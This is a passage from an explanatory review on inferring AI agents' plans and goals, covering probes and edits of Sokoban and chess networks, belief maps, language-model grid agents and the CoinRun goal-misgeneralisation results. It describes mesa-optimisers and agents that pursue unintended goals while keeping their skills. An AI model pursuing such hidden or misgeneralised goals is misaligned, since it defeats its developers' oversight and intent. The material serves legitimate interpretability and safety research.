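The IMPALA result means that internal activity can improve predictions even when the agent does not plan. Chung and colleagues suggest that the gains may arise because the activity contains a plan, or only because it describes the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The same doubt applies to the probes of Bush and colleagues. Their control is weak because a weighted sum over a few squares of the board cannot compute a route. The high scores show that the network, not the probe, worked out the future moves, but it might have needed only rules of thumb to do so.

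Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The internal activity of the DRC agent and IMPALA did not help with this prediction. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so the networks had probably learned to ignore it. A network may therefore contain no usable information about an outcome that its actions affect. Failure to find any trace of the vase in the delivery robot's network is some evidence that the robot isn't aiming to break it.

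An investigator who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the plan. When Chung and colleagues ran the two model-free agents in an accurate learned model of the game, the simulations predicted behaviour better than even the explicit planners' plans did. When they made the world models inaccurate in three ways, including shrinking them and making actions fail at random, action predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. If the MDP is correct, the main reason to look inside the network is to learn how the agent selects its actions.

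### How the plan takes shape

If the arrows on the map are a plan, they should develop as the network computes. Bush and colleagues decoded them after each tick. In one level, the arrows first lead a box through a short corridor, where the box would block the agent from reaching its far side. Over the next ticks, a longer route that works replaces this one. In other levels, the arrows grow forwards from a box, backwards from a goal square, or along several routes at once.

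This resembles bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two paths meet. The active-inference agents of Friston and colleagues also work backwards, marking states from an intended end state. Friston and colleagues programmed this procedure into their agents, whereas the Sokoban network learned its own from reward alone.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could decode its plans well.

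Evaluation has the weakest support of the three criteria. Any computation that settles gradually on an answer would come to match later behaviour more closely. The abandoned corridor is stronger evidence, but it comes from a level built by hand to make the plan easy to see, and Bush and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the solution. In one type the agent has to walk to the boxes, and in the other it has to push a box to a goal square. There were 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

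The researchers intervened using the weights the probes had learned. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short way, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long way. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Walking, trained probe | Walking, untrained probe | Pushing, trained probe | Pushing, untrained probe |
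|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the walking levels, the success rates of the untrained control patterns had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some of these patterns must have redirected the agent quite often. The success rates of patterns from trained probes varied by no more than about two points.

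The intervention marked only the start of the longer route, and the network supplied the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changes to a new route. The agent still brought the boxes to the goal squares, so the edit changed the route but not the end state. We would expect this of an agent that builds a route to a fixed end state, and it is much stronger evidence than a successful probe.

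In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six AI agents the same research question and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the published findings. Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the group's reports recovered 75.8% of them on average. The group did best at decoding future moves and worse at interventions, and it missed the bidirectional search. The original paper may have been in the underlying language models' training data, although other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19%. An investigator could already delegate much of the probing, but the parts that provide the most evidence about intention still seem the hardest to automate.

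### The mechanism in the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues went further, tracing how the weights of another DRC network produce the plan. They found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and they call 59 of these path channels. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the other 37 channels, some hold the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

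Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps ten to fifty. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

The plan develops through four mechanisms:

- **Starting:** Filters that respond to boxes, goal squares and the agent place the first pieces of a path next to them.
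- **Extending:** Other filters copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, forwards from a box and backwards from a goal square. Weaker filters pass it to a channel for a different direction, so a path mostly turns only when it cannot go straight on.
- **Pruning:** Walls produce negative values. The extending filters spread these back along the path, which erases its last steps and lets an alternative grow.
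- **Choosing:** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains active.

The network then copies the box's path into the channels for the agent's own movement, picks the next step and acts on it. Although training was model-free, the extending filters contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after each push. Pruning also provides some of the evidence for evaluation that the decoded examples could not, because the network removes a path based on what would happen at its end.

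Several tests support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier computation, the network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than others, they also repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

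Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for patterns taken from probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. They conclude that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked about 99% of the time, but these channels come just before the network's output, so the result is weak evidence of planning.

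To test pruning, they looked for moments when part of a path collapsed next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. A lower figure is expected in short-term channels, because their negative values also help to choose between directions.

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but this preference is a by-product of how the network builds paths. The path channels contain no penalty for length, and a short path is usually chosen because it is the first to connect the box with the goal square. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the goal. The network completed both and took the longer one. The mechanism therefore matters for attributing aims, because an observer who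 didn't know it might say that the agent is trying to save steps, especially as each step slightly reduces the agent's reward.

The network is presented as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The search is well documented, but the goal is simple. Every board shows the goal squares, and the path pieces start wherever the filters detect one of them.

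Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and extending filters in four other networks that they trained separately, so much of the account holds beyond this one network. But they cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by a single square sometimes changes which plan wins, and they have not analysed any other network design.

### A plan that the network does not follow

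In chess, a network can compute the right plan and then output a different move. Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents later moves of the best line of play, and that disturbing these representations makes the correct first move less likely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processes several lines of play.

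In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to each intermediate layer to see which move the network would have made if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct solution but the final layer gave another move. Under the same selection rules, the network solved 23,601 puzzles.

The look-ahead worked normally in the failed puzzles. Probes could still decode the later moves, and disturbing them still lowered the probability of the correct move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the failed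 puzzles.

An investigator who finds a plan for a collision in a car's network after an accident still has to alter the plan in the situation that led to the accident and see whether the car's action changes. This is true even if such plans usually affect what the car does. Harmless behaviour also does not prove that a network contains no harmful plan.

### Probing other agents

Most of the newer work on other agents stops at decoding. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to recurrent Sokoban networks that run through their layers only once per move. They adjusted the probes so that about 93% of predicted moves were correct. At the start of a game, the probes found more of the agent's future moves in a four-layer network than in a two-layer one. The two-layer network caught up over the next few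 steps, and both played almost equally well. So a shallow network may spread its planning over several moves, and someone who examines only the first state could mistake an unfinished plan for a missing one.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends probing to driving policies, looking for both the car's own plan and predictions about surrounding vehicles. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) looks for subgoals instead of moves, in a network trained to continue recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The recordings did not label the subgoals, but probes identified them, with accuracy jumping from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. Results are similar for language-model agents. Arghal and colleagues partly decoded their agent's upcoming moves.

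### Recording expectations during training

Instead of searching a finished network, a developer can record what the agent expects while it learns. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, add a second table to Q-learning, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, the belief map H holds the expected number of visits to every state–action pair from then on, with the usual discount. Each training step updates both tables in the same way:

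Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a))

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate and a* is the action with the highest Q value in the next state s′. The term 1(s, a) counts one visit to the current state and action, and it takes the place that the reward r has in the rule for Q.

Yau and colleagues proved that if both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q value at every point in training. This is true at the start because everything is zero, and each update preserves it.

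For the delivery robot that values arrival at 1 and breakage at 0.2, the belief map without discounting contains 0.95 expected arrivals and 0.60 expected breakages for the short route, and 0.90 and 0.10 for the long one. These figures show that 0.10 of the short route's 0.15 lead in value comes from the higher expected breakage of the vase, and 0.05 from the higher expected arrival of the parcel.

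A robot rewarded only for arriving learns the same expectations, including the 0.60 breakages, but the vase contributes nothing to its values. The belief map alone doesn't separate side effects from aims. Combining it with the training reward shows how much each outcome contributed to the choice.

Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can reconstruct such explanations after training if the MDP has several optimal policies. In their example, an agent first moves up or down without reward. From either place, it then has two actions, one earning 2 and the other 1. The starting state has a value of 2 either way, so its value does not show whether the agent expects to go up or down.

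This proof supports only a weaker claim. An investigator who has the policy and the MDP can follow the policy and see where it leads. The proof also does not rule out decoding a plan from a network like the Sokoban agent's, whose internal activity contains far more than a single value.

Information about how the agent's expectations differed from reality may be lost after training. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. In its belief map, the chance that another card would take it over 21 was too high, so it stopped drawing too early. Someone watching it play could see that it stopped too early, but not what it had expected to happen.

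The method's guarantee covers only tables, because neural networks start from random weights rather than zero. Yau and colleagues nevertheless obtained plausible maps from networks in a taxi game, where several possible routes narrowed to one as the taxi approached its destination. The method also requires someone to have set up the recording before training began, which is the larger obstacle for an investigator.

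### From a route to a target

Suppose that a neural network controls the delivery robot, and that a probe can read the network's estimate of how likely each route is to break the vase. A robot that takes care to protect the vase needs the same estimate, so finding it would not show that the robot has the goal of breaking the vase.

Editing the prediction would be more informative. Suppose the investigator changes the network's activity so that it predicts the long route will certainly break the vase, and changes nothing else. For the robot that values breakage at 0.2, the long route is now worth 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10, more than the short route's 1.07, so the robot should switch to the long route. A robot that values only arrival should not switch, and neither should one that assigns breakage a negative value.

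This is close to the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, which fixes an outcome in the environment and watches the policy. The robot may not notice a change in the environment, and editing the network avoids that problem. But an edit can also change behaviour by disrupting the network, as untrained patterns sometimes did in Sokoban, so the investigator should also try random edits of the same size.

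Knowing the mechanism could even reveal a target that nobody has named. In the Sokoban network, the backward paths begin at the goal squares. If the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun also searched backwards, researchers could check whether their paths began at the coin or at the end of the level. This check would work only for a network that searches backwards, and an unfamiliar one may not.

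## Telling a mistaken belief from a missing goal

An investigator can mistake an agent's goal even when a plan clearly controls the agent's actions, because the agent may have misread its surroundings. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a self-driving car that confuses 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, so it accelerates to 80 in a 30 km/h zone. An investigator using the intention quotient would count this as evidence of intentional speeding in slow zones, but inspecting the car's internals might show that it was only trying to drive as fast as the limit allows.

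Cano Córdoba calls this an inherent limitation of the method, but argues that the difference hardly matters to other road users. Because the car speeds systematically, it is equivalent for them to a car that speeds on purpose.

This is a good reply if the question is how dangerous the car is. But the two cars need different repairs, since better sign recognition would stop only the first from speeding. They would also behave differently if they got the limit another way, such as from a roadside transmitter, because only the car that misread the sign would slow down.

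### Why a policy mixes beliefs with goals

An agent's actions depend on both its goals and its beliefs. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey how economists and computer scientists infer the causes of choices. The economists try to use a single decision rule to recover a person's reward function, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. A change in one of these can offset a change in another, leaving the decision rule the same.

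For example, suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase. If its beliefs are correct, the short route is worth 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65 and the long route 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.85, so it takes the long route. But if it wrongly believes the short route breaks the vase with probability 0.05, it values that route at 0.925 and takes it. Inverse reinforcement learning with the true probabilities would then give a penalty of at most 0.1 for breaking the vase.

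When people explain behaviour, they consider both mistaken beliefs and missing goals. In an experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained an agent's choices without knowing what it liked or whether its beliefs were accurate. False beliefs and preferences were both more popular explanations than inconsistency over time. A computer model that inferred the agent's properties from its actions produced the same pattern.

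The investigator can sometimes tell a mistaken belief from a missing goal by correcting the belief. A robot that wants to protect the vase switches to the long route when shown how exposed the vase is, while an indifferent robot does not. When correction is impossible, or the agent might ignore it, the investigator can try to read the belief from the agent's internal activity.

### A language model on a grid

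Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that they had navigate a grid to a marked square. The model receives a text drawing of the whole grid before each move, so it always has information about the walls and the goal, though it may still represent them wrongly.

The first tests were of behaviour. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

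The agent was less reliable when there was a key but no door. It collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short paths, with a key on one of them. There, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in a matching grid without the key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. A mistaken belief could also explain the behaviour. According to the instructions, the agent must have a key to open a door, so a model that did not detect the absence of a door might have believed it needed the key. Telling the model that the grid has no door would help to separate these explanations.

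### Decoding the model's map

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activity at the end of the prompt, before it started to reason. A probe receives this activity and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every square produces a map.

A small neural network probe classified about 70% of the squares correctly. A linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly, so the model does not seem to store the map in a simple form. The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked several nearby squares and were less reliable about walls. Even on the largest grids (15 × 15), the most likely positions were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

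Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

However, some of these matches would occur by chance. In a grid with few walls, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real map has a good chance of being right on almost any inaccurate one. In a maze, usually only one move is right. The share of explained errors fit this pattern, falling from 88.4% in the sparsest grids where the model made errors to 37.4% in the mazes. A useful baseline would be the share explained by a map decoded from a different grid.

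The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well than the true grid. About 87% of the moves were optimal in the true grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the maps. On the largest grids, the map accounted for 60.1% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid, while the true grid accounted for 61.1% of those wrong on the map. If the model were acting on the decoded map, we would expect the map to predict its moves better than this.

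Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the way they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, more of the moves fit the maps than fit the true grid. But this result is hard to interpret, because any move is more likely to fit one of several candidates than a single one.

### Plans before and after reasoning

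The model writes out its reasoning before it moves. The probes decoded maps with 75% accuracy before this reasoning and 60% accuracy after it.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using the model's activity from before reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, the activity from before reasoning was more informative, although the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Larger decoders were not consistently better, which suggests that the decoder was not computing the route itself.

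Reasoning may shift the model's activity from the layout and the longer route towards the next move, or the map may become harder to find in the places the researchers examined. The model can consult the drawing in its prompt at any time, so it doesn't need to keep a copy of the map in its activity at the end of its reasoning.

To test whether the decoded information affects the model's choices, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers at once always changed the move, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or those just before the answer.

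This is much weaker evidence than the edits to the Sokoban network, where changing one layer was often enough to redirect the agent. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is like giving it a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is almost the same as replacing the answer. Neither replacement shows that the model used the map the probes found.

### Splitting regret in two

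Four members of the same group also worked on *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well an action fits both the agent's belief and its values.

Let v(s, a) be the value to the agent of what action a leads to in state s. The agent is unsure of the state, and E stands for the average over the states it considers possible, weighted by how probable it thinks they are. If it takes action a, two quantities describe its choice:

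R = max over a′ of E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

I = E[max over a′ of v(s, a′)] − max over a′ of E[v(s, a′)]

The belief-action gap, R, is how much worse the agent's action is than the best action given its belief. The value of knowing the state, I, is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before choosing. Their sum is the expected regret, the average loss compared with an agent that always knows the state.

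In the speed sign example, there are two states, a limit of 30 and a limit of 80. Suppose driving at the limit is worth 1, driving at 30 where the limit is 80 is worth 0.5, and driving at 80 where the limit is 30 is worth 0. Two cars drive at 80 in a 30 zone. The first has misread the sign and assigns 90% probability to a limit of 80, while the second assigns 90% probability to a limit of 30.

| | Car that misread the sign | Car that read it correctly |
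|---|---|---|
| Expected value of driving at 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Expected value of driving at 30 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0 | 0.85 |
| Value of knowing the state (I) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expected regret | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The first car makes the best choice given its belief, so its gap is 0. The second car's gap is large, so either it does not value keeping to the limit or it failed to act on what it knew.

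The value of knowing the state measures uncertainty rather than error. If the first car were completely sure that the limit was 80, both quantities would be 0, even though the car would be driving at 80 in a 30 zone. To detect a mistaken belief, the investigator still has to compare the belief with the true state.

The example also assumes that we know which values to test. Okcu and colleagues instead infer them from the agent's actions. If a car always speeds, they could infer that it values speeding, and its gap would then be close to 0. With inferred values, the gap measures whether an agent acts consistently, so a small gap does not show that it has the goal its designers intended.

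### What reasoning changed

Okcu and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B on a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its values, they fitted a second model that scores each action by the state it leads to. Over 3,194 decisions, they compared the moves GPT-OSS-20B made without reasoning with those it made after reasoning.

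| Average | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, but the beliefs were more spread out, as measured by entropy. In states the probes had not been trained on, their best guess of the model's position was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not come from a sharper estimate of the state.

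They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average. In the median decision, the last change came 49% of the way through the reasoning, so about half of the text came after the model had in effect decided.

Corrected beliefs do not seem to explain most of these changes. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its current state: whether each of the four neighbouring squares was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. About 83% of its answers were correct both before and after the preference settled. The preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

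These six questions leave out much of the information the model needs, though. It could answer them all correctly and still be wrong about where a corridor leads or which side of the door the goal is on. It also answered them separately from choosing its move, so the answers may contain information that it did not use in the decision.

### Changing the text and changing the activity

The model's written reasoning strongly affected its choice. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the prompt.

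A single sentence could be enough to change the model's preferred move. Adding a remark that the correct move was the one the model currently ranked second always made it switch to that move if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. At 0.95 or above, the remark still made it switch 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

Edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. A probe on the activity at the last 12 tokens of reasoning could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. But pushing that activity towards a particular move produced the move in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity at those tokens in one layer with activity from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

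Okcu and colleagues stress that this does not prove the information is unused, because other edits might work. An investigator can intervene more easily in the text. If a language model controlled the speeding car, the investigator could insert the correct limit into the model's reasoning and see whether the car slowed down. The inserted sentence should only state the limit. If it also recommended slowing down, the car might slow down because the model follows suggestions, which would reveal little about the model's goal.

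### Why the two studies disagree

Arghal and colleagues trace many of a language model's failures to mistaken beliefs about the grid. Okcu and colleagues, who studied the same model, put more emphasis on failures to act on available information. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in their methods.

The two methods differ in what they count as a belief. The maps of Arghal and colleagues include the walls and the goal. Okcu and colleagues estimate only the agent's position, the key and the door, and compute the result of every action from the true layout. If the model has a wrong belief about a wall, their method counts the resulting mistake as inconsistency. The earlier probes decoded walls poorly, so this could account for part of the belief-action gap.

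The studies also use different standards to judge the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues assume that it aims to take the shortest route to the goal. Okcu and colleagues use the values they fitted, which correctly predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2% without it. Guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. With predictions this poor, a large gap may mean that the fitted values are wrong rather than that the model is inconsistent.

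This also makes the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 harder to interpret. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two conditions, and the values matched the moves much better after reasoning, which may partly explain why the gap narrowed.

A control experiment suggests that the fitting procedure works. In a separate grid with four rooms, the same kind of value model predicted 45.4% of the language model's moves, but 96.0% of optimal moves when Okcu and colleagues trained and tested it on those. Optimal moves follow a consistent ranking of states by distance from the goal. The language model's moves apparently follow no ranking that the method can find, perhaps because they are noisy or depend on more than the value of the next state.

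### Does the agent use what the probe finds?

Both studies rely on probes to represent the model's beliefs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining neural networks, warns that a probe may pick up information that remains from earlier processing but that the network no longer uses.

The opposite error is possible too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activity for the objects, but swapping this activity did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping it changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count.

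*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a more direct test, which is to remove the information and check whether the behaviour changes. If an investigator can erase the speed limit from the car's activity and the car still drives at 80, the decoded limit was probably not the reason for its speed. If the car slows down, a random erasure of the same size is again a useful control.

### Beyond one small model

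GPT-OSS-20B is a small model by current standards, and walking through grids is a narrow task, but similar gaps between belief and action appear elsewhere. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B in games with hidden information. In one game, a model played repeatedly against an opponent whose fixed strategy it had to infer from past moves.

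A linear probe could estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's activity. In about 95% of games, the best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. The payoffs are known here, so the result does not depend on inferred values. It also holds whether or not the model used the decoded information, because it shows only that the activity contained enough information for better play.

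For the opponent's strategy, though, a probe trained directly on the game history did almost as well as the one trained on the model's activity. The activity may therefore have contained little more than a record of past moves, from which the probe computed the strategy. For quantities that were harder to compute from the history, such as the opponent's type, the probe trained on the history performed close to chance, so the model itself must have done some of the computation.

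In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested larger models and used their written beliefs instead of probes. Each model managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. It had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from unreliable signs, and explain every order in writing. A score of 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs, and a score of 1 matches a policy that computes exact probabilities from the same observations.

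Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Yet their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and the two models that did worse than the simple rule identified problems slightly faster than the other two. The test setup may explain some of the shortfall, because the reference policy knew the simulation's exact probabilities and the models had only a description in words.

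The models had been told the costs, and they made mistakes in both directions. Sometimes they ordered too little too late, and sometimes they paid more for protection than it was worth. This looks more like poor decision-making than a hidden goal, which would tend to push the errors in one direction.

The same check would help with the car. If it had read the sign correctly and still drove at 80, its goal may have been to speed, or it may have been bad at matching its speed to a known limit. In the second case, we would expect it to drive too slowly in some other zones.

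## Predicting what the agent will do elsewhere

Attributing a goal to an agent is useful only if the goal helps predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has observed. A car that misreads speed limits and a car whose goal is to go fast may behave identically on every test road. Anyone deciding whether to allow them on other roads needs to know where their behaviour would differ.

### Goals that separate after training

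Two goals can have the same optimal actions in every situation that an agent meets during training. Training then doesn't favour either goal, and we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which one it has learned until the two conflict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if another goal has the same optimal policies as the intended one in all training environments, but very different ones in other environments, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal there. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is.

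The classic example is the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues. In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and going to the coin required the same actions. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck or dies fails differently, because it has lost the skills.

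A high score for goal-directedness does not rule out goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues used the method of Orseau and colleagues to compute the probability that a policy was an agent rather than a device. A policy that went to the goal's old location scored 0.9999, as did one that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that got stuck when it started from a new place scored 0.07.

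The researchers needed a further experiment to find out whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall, so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The training algorithm had also produced a second network, which estimates the value of each state, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. An investigator who relied on those estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

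The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, and says that the agent went to the coin's original location. This accurately describes the agent's behaviour in the ordinary test levels, but treating that location as the agent's goal would give the wrong prediction for the permeable wall.

### Which goal does the agent learn?

When several goals match the reward function, it often doesn't show which one an agent will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape.

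A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It had learned to treat collecting keys as if it were a goal, rather than a way to open chests.

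More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour in the test. But the variation has to be large enough. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to the corner even after training with the cheese placed anywhere in a small region around that corner.

A later system described in *CoinRun* kept learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had moved. It went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines more broadly whether one can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 training procedures and tests the agents from each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

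### What can be predicted from behaviour alone?

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that always takes the best action according to its own causal model of the world. Ward and colleagues used similar models to define intention.

The main assumption is that the agent is grounded in its training environment: for every action, the agent's model gives the correct probabilities for everything the investigator can observe there, including the utility. An investigator who has seen the results of every action in training can then work out which action the agent prefers.

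This may no longer be possible if someone intervenes in the environment, because two models can agree about everything observed in training and disagree about the effects of the intervention. Bellot and colleagues therefore define two degrees of predictability:

- An agent is weakly predictable if the investigator can rule out at least one action, because it is not the best one in any model that fits the training data.
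- An agent is strongly predictable if the investigator can rule out all actions but one.

Suppose the intervention forces some variable to take the value z. In training, the variable had this value with probability q, whatever the agent did, and action d then had an average utility of m(d), on a scale from 0 to 1. The other cases, a share of 1 − q, provide no information about what would have happened with the value z. A model that fits the data can assign them any utility from 0 to 1. The agent's estimate of the utility of d after the intervention therefore lies between

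q × m(d) and q × m(d) + 1 − q.

The investigator can rule out an action d* if some other action d is better even when we assume the lowest value for d and the highest for d*:

q × m(d) − (q × m(d*) + 1 − q) > 0.

This is a simple version of the paper's condition, which also covers agents that know something about the particular case before they act. If the inequality fails, the data fit at least one model in which d* is better than d. Because utilities differ by at most 1, the inequality can hold only if q is greater than one half. So if an intervention makes an unusual circumstance universal, the training data can't rule out any action, however clear the agent's preferences were in training.

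### Two treatments

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels. The table shows what happened in training, as shares of all patients.

| Blood pressure | Patients | Successes if all receive A | Successes if all receive B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Level 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

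Patients now also take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Treatment B looks better because, among patients who were already at that level, it worked for all who took it, while A worked for only half. But these patients may differ from the others in some way, such as general fitness, that affects both their blood pressure and their response to treatment.

The other 60% of patients could respond in any way to either treatment at level 1, so A's success rate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and B's from 0.4 to 1. B's advantage over A could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the investigator cannot rule out either treatment.

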